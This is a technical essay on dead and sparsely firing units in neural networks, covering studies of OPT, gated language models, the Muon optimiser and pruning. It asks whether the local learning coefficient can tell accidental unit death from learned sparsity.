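Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found silent units in OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They tested the models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text and code. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of units never fired. The silent units were in the first half of the network, and almost every unit in the second half fired on some of the data.

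Voita and colleagues leave open whether these units can never fire or fire only on very rare patterns. A test on 20 million tokens can't distinguish the two, because a unit that fires once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of staying silent throughout, but would fire about 300 times on a training set of 30 billion tokens.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break down a model's activations into many rarely active features. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts dead features over windows of 10 to 50 million tokens and notes that counting within a single batch often marks rare features as dead.

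Some live units in OPT's early layers fire sparsely and have an identifiable function, which is to detect a handful of tokens, usually variants of one word. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 of these token detectors in the 66-billion-parameter model. One responded to "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. It made words such as "patterns" and "conditions" more likely to come next, and "weather" itself less likely. Over 80% of the detectors made the token they had just detected less likely to come next.

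Other units responded to a token's position in the text instead of its content. Some fired only on the first few tokens. These are the closest examples in OPT to conditional silence, because they would look dead if tested on passages with the openings removed. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten positional units together covered all the possible positions, and none was redundant.

### Current models with gated units

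Most newer language models use SwiGLU units, which multiply a Swish gate by a second weighted sum. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among these models. Swish, also called SiLU, is almost never exactly zero, so counting zeros no longer measures sparsity.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, instead measured how many activations can be set to zero in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5 with little loss of accuracy. For each token, they kept the largest activations that together made up a chosen share of the layer's total absolute activation and set the rest to zero. If the activations are 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 and the share is 90%, the first three are kept and the other two are set to zero, so the sparsity is 40%. A model's critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which it keeps at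 least 99% of its original accuracy.

Critical sparsity tended to increase with model size and varied between tasks. It was highest when activations were removed after the gate was multiplied by the second sum. This is evidence of something like sparse firing, but it doesn't identify dead units, because which activations are removed changes with every token. The removed activations also need not correspond to exactly flat directions, because removing them can reduce accuracy by up to 1%.

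Direct counts suggest that few units in these models are completely idle. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found consistently few dead units in Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and more in the early layers of Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. It suggests that SiLU explains the low counts. Part of the difference may come from how dead units are measured, since a SiLU unit that contributes almost nothing still has a small non-zero output. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) ran a similar check on Mamba, which has no attention layers, using groups of activation directions instead of single units. Only a small fraction had consistently low activation across a large, varied dataset.

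The optimiser can make a large difference, though. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) examined models trained with Muon, an optimiser that some developers of large language models now use. Muon makes the overall update to a weight matrix equally strong in every direction, but it does not update every unit equally. Suppose the averaged gradients for three units with two inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0). Muon leaves them almost unchanged, so the third unit's update is still a hundred times smaller than the others'. A unit with small gradients therefore learns slowly, which can keep its gradients small.

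Dewulf and colleagues call a unit dead if its share of the update is below 1% of the average and its activation is below 5% of the layer's median. By this test, about 5,630 of the 524,288 units in Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model, were dead, mostly in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 2,340 of the 8,192 units in the first layer (29%) were dead. These units had low average activity on all the text tested, but they were not necessarily silent, because a unit that fires strongly on very few tokens could meet both conditions. Dewulf and colleagues acknowledge that their test may confuse dead units with ones that represent stable features.

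Conditional silence probably doesn't explain most of these units. Dewulf and colleagues repeated the test on code, mathematics and two collections of web text, and over 99% of the units that were dead on one dataset were dead on all the others. Some might still respond to material that none of the datasets contained.

Dead units do not seem to have helped these models. In a model with 340 million parameters, a version of Muon that gives every unit an update of the same size eliminated the dead units and lowered the validation loss from 2.591 to 2.561. The benchmark results are less clear. Among models with 1.1 billion parameters, the one trained with this version averaged 55.5 across eight tests, slightly below the 56.0 for ordinary Muon, while the one trained with Aurora, a more elaborate method that also prevents unit death, averaged 57.2.

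### Sparsity from a penalty on activity

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, made sparsity an explicit goal. Their models used ReLU instead of Swish in the gated units, which made exact zeros possible again. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an average of 911 of the 5,632 units in a layer were active for each token. Cetin and colleagues then added a penalty on the average absolute activation. At the strength they recommend, the average fell to 29 active units, or 0.5% of the layer.

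The number of active units still varied widely from token to token. Fragments of web addresses and of contractions such as "doesn't" activated the fewest units, and the token that follows such fragments is easy to predict. Informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most.

The penalty also produced dead units. On average across layers, more than 30% of units were inactive on every token in a training step of about a million tokens, and Cetin and colleagues describe them as permanently inactive. Each unit has 2,048 weights each for its gate, its second sum and its output. If the dead units' gates are off by a margin on all text, about 290 million weights, roughly a fifth of the model, can change slightly without changing the loss. This holds even when the loss includes the penalty, because the penalty applies to activations and a dead unit's activation stays at zero.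 A penalty on the weights themselves would remove this flatness.

The penalty made the model sparser but slightly raised the original loss. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in predicting the next token, was 2.297 with the penalty and 2.255 without it. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2% with the penalty and 46.4% without it.

The penalty encouraged sparse firing, and some unit death seems to have been a side effect. The penalty depends on total activity, which can be the same whether a few units fire often or many fire rarely. When Cetin and colleagues reinitialised the gate weights of dead units during training, the average number of active units stayed at 29 and the cross-entropy was almost the same, at 2.298.

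### Killing units on purpose

Demon Pruning, a method from Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, uses unit death to make a network smaller during training. It changes ordinary training in three ways:

1. It penalises the scale γ of each batch-normalised filter. The penalty starts weak, strengthens and then fades, so the surviving filters have time to recover.
2. It adds a little Gaussian noise to the weights of live units, which can push those near the boundary into the dead region.
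3. Every 1,000 steps, by default, it checks a sample of training examples and removes the units that are silent on all of them.

A higher peak penalty gives a smaller network. Nobody has to decide in advance how many units each layer should lose.

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, using the ImageNet photo collection and the Adam optimiser. The table compares it with the full network and the most accurate rival at about 80% weight sparsity (the share of weights removed).

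| Method | Test accuracy | Units removed | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 74.98% | none | none |
| Demon Pruning | 71.52% | 61.83% | 80.13% |
| EarlySNAP | 68.67% | 51.70% | 80.37% |

Removing units eliminates a larger share of the weights than of the units, because a weight disappears if the unit at either end is removed. If two neighbouring layers each keep 38% of their units, about 15% of the weights between them remain. The smaller network needed about half as much computation to classify an image, and training took 19% less time.

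Demon Pruning's advantage over other methods was less consistent when training used SGD with momentum. It was about level with them on ResNet-18, worse on another image classifier at high sparsity, and slightly better on ResNet-50. The other methods also weren't trained with the same penalty schedule, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing which neurons to remove by whether they are dead.

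Adding noise to all units instead of only live ones gave similar results when the rest of the method stayed the same, presumably because regular removal leaves dead units little time to revive. For ResNet-18 with Adam, removing dead units during training instead of at the end made almost no difference to accuracy or sparsity. The units were therefore of little use once dead, though they might have been useful if they had stayed alive. The pruned ResNet-50 was 3.46 percentage points less accurate than the full one.

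### What "deliberate" can mean

An optimiser has no intentions, so calling a network deliberately sparse is imprecise. It could mean that sparsity lowers the loss, that it lowers a penalty added to the loss, that the Bayesian posterior favours it, or that the network's learned algorithm depends on it.

In Cetin and colleagues' model, the penalty favoured low activity, although the original loss was slightly lower without the penalty. In the toy model's 5-gon, the posterior favours a dead output over a constant one when data are scarce, although the constant output gives a lower loss. The dead units in Muon-trained models may not be favoured in any of these ways, since the evidence points to the optimiser's uneven updates as the cause.

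"Favoured by the loss" can mean that reducing a unit's activity lowers the loss at initialisation, or that the finished network benefits from the unit being inactive. The first is usually true because the unit contributes only noise at initialisation, but it doesn't imply the second. The random-label experiments show that sparse firing can appear even when the task has no pattern for it to reflect.

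One can test whether an algorithm needs a unit's silence by deleting the unit and, separately, forcing it to fire. If deletion harms the output on some inputs and forced firing harms it on others, the network depends on the unit being selective. Forced firing alone is not enough, because it would also harm the output if the unit were dead and useless but had nonzero outgoing weights. Deleting such a unit harms nothing. For a conditionally silent unit, the test has to include data from the distribution on which it fires.

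The posterior can also disfavour a unit whose selectivity the algorithm needs. Take the unit that fires only for "weather", and suppose that the 1,000 words are equally likely, that the correct output is 1 for "weather" and 0 for the others, and that the data contain Gaussian noise with variance 1. The loss is then half the squared error. A detector that outputs 1 for "weather" lowers the loss by 0.0005 compared with a dead unit. It adds 1/2 to the coefficient, because the data constrain only its output for that one word. Ignoring constants, the posterior favours the detector once

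0.0005 n > ½ log n

which happens at about 9,100 examples. With 5,000 examples, "weather" appears about five times, and the posterior still favours the dead unit. A network that has nevertheless learned the detector needs it to stay silent on the other 999 words, and its expected loss is lower than the dead unit's.

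## Can the geometry tell unused units from learned sparsity?

With enough data, the geometry of the loss can distinguish dead units from units that fire rarely, because only the rarely firing units add to the local learning coefficient. It can't show whether a dead unit would have lowered the loss if it had stayed active, because that depends on weights far from the network's current ones, and the coefficient describes only the weights nearby.

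### The argument that it cannot

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The coefficient depends only on the loss function and the point in weight space.
2. An accident of training and a useful simplification can leave a network at the same point.
3. Therefore the coefficient can't show which of them happened.

The coefficient's definition does not depend on how training reached a point. An estimate depends only on the final weights, where the sampler starts, and on the sampler's settings, such as its step size and spring constant. If two runs end with identical weights, their estimates will agree under the same settings, apart from sampling noise.

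The loss function, though, includes the data, the measure of error and the architecture. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) estimates coefficients only for trained transformers, not for the ideal predictors they approximate, because the coefficient depends on the architecture. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) describes a case in which the architecture alone lowers the coefficient, regardless of what the network learns. Layer normalisation shifts each activation vector so that its entries average zero. The vectors reaching the next linear layer therefore span one fewer dimension, which frees one combination of weights for each of that layer's m outputs and lowers the coefficient by m/2. With four outputs, the estimated fall was about 2, as predicted, for input sizes from 6 to 18.

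The argument doesn't require two runs to end with exactly the same weights, which will almost never happen. If the live weights are the same, the coefficient is constant throughout the interior of a dead region. A single large step may leave one unit with a large negative bias, while regularisation may gradually push another across the boundary with small weights. These differences are evidence of how each unit died, but they lie in weights that don't affect the loss, so they don't affect the coefficient.

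Weight decay gradually erases even this evidence. If it shrinks weights by 0.1% per step, a dead unit's weights fall to 5% of their original size after 3,000 steps. Before they vanish, their size gives a rough estimate of when the unit died, which one could compare with the timing of a spike in the learning rate.

Joudaki and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that useful compression also drives units into frozen states. If they are right, training would routinely reach the same kind of point in parameter space whether units froze by accident or because the network learned a simpler solution.

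### Two networks with the same coefficient

Two networks each have 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 5 outputs. The first network's task needs all 100 units, but a learning-rate spike killed 20 of them. The second network's task needs only 80 units, and the 20 spare units are dead. If rescaling is the only other redundancy, each live unit adds 7.5 to the coefficient and the output biases add 2.5. Both networks therefore have a coefficient of 80 × 7.5 + 2.5 = 602.5.

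We can't even work out the number of dead units from that coefficient. The earlier network with 70 fully used units and 30 disconnected ones has the same coefficient but no dead units.

Suppose each of the 20 lost units would have lowered the damaged network's loss by 0.01, or 0.2 in total. With 10,000 examples, a live unit has to lower the loss by only about 0.007 to offset its higher coefficient, so a Bayesian learner would favour using all 100 units. In the economical network, 20 more live units would raise the coefficient by the same amount without lowering the loss.

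How a unit died and whether the network could use it are separate questions. If a spike kills a unit that the task doesn't need, the death is accidental but harmless.

### Replies to the argument

For Bayesian prediction, the coefficient should ignore unused units, because it measures effective complexity. As Murfet told Filan, a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds the lowest possible error by about λ/n, where λ is the coefficient and n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the excess is about 0.06 for the economical network, the same as for a network built with only 80 units. A measure that counted the dead units would predict too large an error. But because the coefficient ignores why a unit is idle, nobody can use it to infer the reason.

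Bushnaq and colleagues want to ignore unused weights for a different reason, which is that such weights obscure the computation researchers are trying to understand. They define an effective parameter count as twice the coefficient, which gives 1,205 of the economical network's 1,605 parameters. To calculate it, they replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the network's original outputs and its outputs after its weights are changed. Unlike the training loss, the behavioural loss distinguishes between different functions with the same average error. It also always has a minimum at the network's current weights, even if training stopped early. But it doesn't help with the damaged network, because it doesn't use the correct outputs and so isn't affected by whether the network lacks units that its task requires.

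Bushnaq and colleagues also propose measuring the coefficient at a chosen tolerance ε instead of in the limit where ε goes to zero. Their example is a single weight with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The coefficient is about 1/4 at tolerances well above c⁴ and 1/2 well below it. (The paper puts the change at c^(1/4), but the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴.)

Repeating this measurement at several tolerances could help separate dead units from rarely firing ones. The earlier unit outputs 1 on one input in 10,000, so if its outgoing weight varies by up to 1, the loss rises by at most 0.00005. At a tolerance of 0.001 the weight adds nothing to the coefficient, but at 0.000001 it adds about 1/2. A dead unit's weights add nothing at any tolerance, as long as they stay within the dead region.

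Another reply is that different training histories usually end at different weights, so measuring more than a single number might preserve some evidence of the history. Shirodkar starts from one frozen set of weights, moves outward along a candidate direction, and records how the Fisher information grows. If it grows at a rate matching a finite order k, the direction belongs to a genuine singularity. For a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights have all collapsed to zero, k is 2 with ReLU or GELU and 3 with squared ReLU. If the Fisher information stays near zero, the direction usually belongs to a symmetry of the architecture.

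This method can locate the flat directions within a network. In DINOv2, an image transformer that Shirodkar fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, no feed-forward unit was close to collapse. Even the unit with the smallest weights in each block had weights 44% to 73% as large as the block's median. The flat directions that Shirodkar identified came from the normalisation and attention layers, so a network can be degenerate without any collapsed units.

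The method doesn't show why a unit died. For a dead ReLU unit with non-zero weights, the Fisher information stays at zero, as it does along a symmetry. Weight decay can change the result once it has shrunk the unit's weights to almost nothing, but that change reflects how long the unit has been dead.

Tracking a network during training gives the strongest evidence about its history. In the damaged network, the coefficient would drop by up to 150 at the spike, and the loss would settle 0.2 above the level the full network could reach. In the economical network, the spare units might die one by one without any lasting change in the loss. The coefficient could fall by the same total in both, so interpreting the fall requires the loss and the learning-rate schedule.

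Murfet said that a significant change in the estimate is "perhaps evidence" of a qualitative change in the posterior, and he expected researchers to test for the corresponding structure with other metrics. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) distinguish which low-loss region a Bayesian learner prefers from how training moves between regions. They rank the regions using exact formulas for the coefficient and study the movement using estimates of it during training.

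The cause may remain uncertain even with a full record of training. For example, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, treats the dispute over dormant units and lost plasticity as unresolved.

### Tests beyond the coefficient

The table shows what five further tests should find in the two example networks.

| Test | Damaged network | Economical network |
|---|---|---|
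| Delete the silent units and re-estimate | loss and coefficient unchanged | loss and coefficient unchanged |
| Revive them and retrain | loss on new data falls | loss on new data hardly changes |
| Vary the seed and learning rate | runs with fewer deaths reach a lower loss | deaths may vary, but the loss hardly changes |
| Change the labels, keep the inputs | the 20 units still get no gradient | the 20 units still get no gradient |
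| Widen the input distribution | some of the 20 may switch on | some of the 20 may switch on |

Deleting the silent units tests whether they are idle but doesn't explain why. If the estimated coefficient falls, the sampler was probably activating them. If the loss on new data rises, some of them were silent only on the original dataset. Deletion can also mislead when layer normalisation acts across the hidden units, because removing a zero changes the mean and variance used to normalise the rest, and therefore the function.

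Researchers could avoid deleting units by using what Murfet calls a weight-restricted coefficient, which measures the coefficient for one part of the network while keeping the other weights fixed. They could apply it to the units that are live both before and after a fall in the estimate for the full network. If the restricted estimate falls too, the dead units' own weights don't account for the whole change.

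Reviving the units and training further comes closest to showing whether the network could use them. A reset like ReDo's leaves the network's outputs unchanged until training resumes. The test needs a control network that trains for equally long without the reset, since the live units may improve anyway. It also needs held-out data, because extra units can lower the training loss by fitting noise.

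Even then, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned to represent more. The 5⁺-gon, for example, has a lower loss than the 5-gon only because it outputs a constant. If the loss doesn't fall, the revived units may have died again or reached a poor minimum.

Results from language models are mixed. When Cetin and colleagues reinitialised dead units in their sparse model, the loss hardly changed, which suggests those units were spare. Preventing unit death under Muon lowered the loss slightly, which suggests some of the dead units would have been useful, although the modified optimiser also changed the live units' updates.

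Varying the seed and learning rate shows how much the number of idle units depends on the task. Shirodkar trained a network with squared-ReLU units to copy a smaller network, so it had spare units. SGD, Adam and AdamW (a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately) drove spare units' weights to zero, but RMSProp, another adaptive optimiser, did not. When Shirodkar added noise to the targets, SGD and Adam still produced collapsed units, but with AdamW the spare units fitted the noise instead. The same task can therefore leave some networks with collapsed units and others with none, depending on the optimiser.

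Shirodkar trained a vision transformer from scratch on 100 classes of ImageNet. Doubling the weight decay raised the average number of dead directions from 14 to 100 with GELU units but lowered it from 4 to 2 with squared-ReLU units.

A comparison of dead-unit counts across runs has to include the loss, and the runs have to differ in whatever might have killed the units. Without the loss, a count that varies with the optimiser doesn't prove that the dead units were useful, because networks can also leave spare capacity in live units. If every run uses the same schedule with the same spike, about the same number of units may die each time, so a stable count doesn't prove that the task determines it.

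Changing the labels helps distinguish dead units from disconnected ones, because only the disconnected ones then get a gradient. Symmetries such as rescaling also survive the change, so one should check the weights of particular units instead of counting all flat directions. Re-estimating the coefficient on the new labels wouldn't work, because the old weights are generally not a minimum of the new loss.

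*From Global to Local* (2025) lists dead ReLU units among data-dependent degeneracies because new inputs may activate them. If realistic new inputs activate a unit, and deleting it worsens the network's output on those inputs, then the unit was useful but inactive on the original data.

Switching on doesn't by itself show that a unit has learned something, since any first-layer unit with non-zero incoming weights will fire on some extreme input. Bushnaq and colleagues note that weight decay pushes weights with no effect on the training data towards zero, so the network responds little to kinds of variation absent from training. A unit that once served another distribution may therefore look unused, because it switches on but its outgoing weights are too small to affect the output much.

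Shirodkar mentions the same possibility for mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to only some of their subnetworks, called experts. An expert can be dead on one body of text and active on another, but Shirodkar had no clean example of this to measure.

### What researchers have tested alongside the coefficient

No known experiment has deleted or revived silent units and then re-estimated the coefficient, but several have varied the training or the data. Lau and colleagues found lower estimates at higher learning rates, but did not count dead units. Cullen and colleagues varied the training settings of quadratic networks on modular arithmetic and found that the estimates correlated with the severity of grokking and tracked the start of generalisation.

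Their formula shows why such experiments should also count units. Under certain conditions, each distinct non-zero unit adds (3p − 1)/2 to the coefficient, which is 79 for p = 53. The formula is the same whether the other units disappeared because the network found a general rule or because the optimiser removed them. (A spare quadratic unit with zero weights may still add something, because it has no dead region around it.)

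*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* studied transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in their input, and varied M, the number of different rules in the training data. A network can rely on the rules in its training data, or it can use ridge regression, a general method for fitting a line. For small M the trained networks used the first approach, and their estimated coefficients rose with M until they passed the level for ridge regression. Above M = 32 the estimates unexpectedly levelled off, perhaps because the networks only partly learned the solution based on the training rules. The researchers knew both solutions in advance, so they could compare the estimates with an independent account of what the networks should compute.

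### Does a fall in the coefficient mark learned structure?

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, make a detailed case for using changes in the coefficient to study development. They divided the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and a regression model with about 50,000 into stages at the points where the estimated coefficient levelled off. Most stages coincided with changes in behaviour or internal structure. The language model, for example, first learned which token tends to follow which, then learned common longer phrases, and later formed a circuit that continues patterns from earlier in the text. Runs with other seeds had similar stages, so the stages were not an accident of one run, but this doesn't rule out a systematic effect of the optimiser.

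The estimate rose in some stages and fell in others. Hoogland and colleagues describe the falls as a simplification of the model's computational structure, but say the mechanism is "not fully clear". They also leave it to future work to establish a causal connection between degeneracy and structure.

Dead feed-forward units can't explain the fall in the language model's estimate, because the model had only attention layers. The estimate fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while heads that attend to the previous token were forming. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible.

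The regression model did have feed-forward layers. Its estimate fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. By the end, its prediction came from a few of its 64 internal coordinates. The others resemble disconnected units because they still carry activity but have little direct effect on the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this collapse explains part of the fall in the estimate.

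To explain how such a collapse could lower the coefficient, they consider two linear maps in a row. If the first map loses one rank, its outputs span one dimension fewer, so for each output of the second map, one combination of weights no longer affects the result. They conclude that the coefficient falls by half the number of the second map's outputs.

This treats the first map as fixed. With five inputs and one output, only the five entries of the combined map affect the result. If both maps can vary and the second isn't zero, the coefficient is 5/2 whether the first map has rank 5 or rank 4, and however many intermediate coordinates the second map uses. In this simplified case, the collapse lets individual weights vary freely where previously they could do so only in combination with others, but it doesn't lower the coefficient. The real model has normalisation and attention between its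 linear maps, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the precise relation between structure and degeneracy is unclear there.

They also tested the regression model on a wider range of inputs. While the coefficient fell, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on inputs with more than about three times the usual variance. If the model became simpler, the simplification hurt its performance on unusual inputs. The test doesn't show whether the collapsed coordinates caused this.

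Critics mainly doubt that one number can reveal much about a network's internals. Bushnaq and colleagues think the standard tools of singular learning theory are not completely suited to finding degeneracy inside networks. Shirodkar objects that the estimate doesn't show where in the network the flatness lies. A fall in the estimate could still reflect learned structure, but both objections are reasons to publish more than the curve.

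For dead units, a report of a falling coefficient should include:

1. the number of silent units in each layer before and after the fall, the threshold and dataset used to find them, and a separate count of units that fire rarely;
2. the training and test loss over the same period, and any changes to the learning rate or other settings;
3. an estimate restricted to the units that remained live, and the effect of reviving the others;
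4. the individual estimates from several seeds, not only their average.

Sampling can fail without an obvious sign in the average, so the individual estimates matter. In one test in *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*, the predicted fall was 5.0. The estimates from different seeds had a median of 3.68, but they clustered around 3 and between 7 and 8.

The number of units that die limits how much of a fall in the coefficient their deaths can explain. In the network with one hidden layer, 20 deaths normally account for a fall of at most 150. If the coefficient falls by 300, at least half of the fall must have another source. If it falls by 100, the deaths could explain all of it, but they may explain less, because units that fired rarely before they died may have added little to the estimate. The limit is higher in a deeper network, since earlier units that fed only the dead ones also become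 idle.
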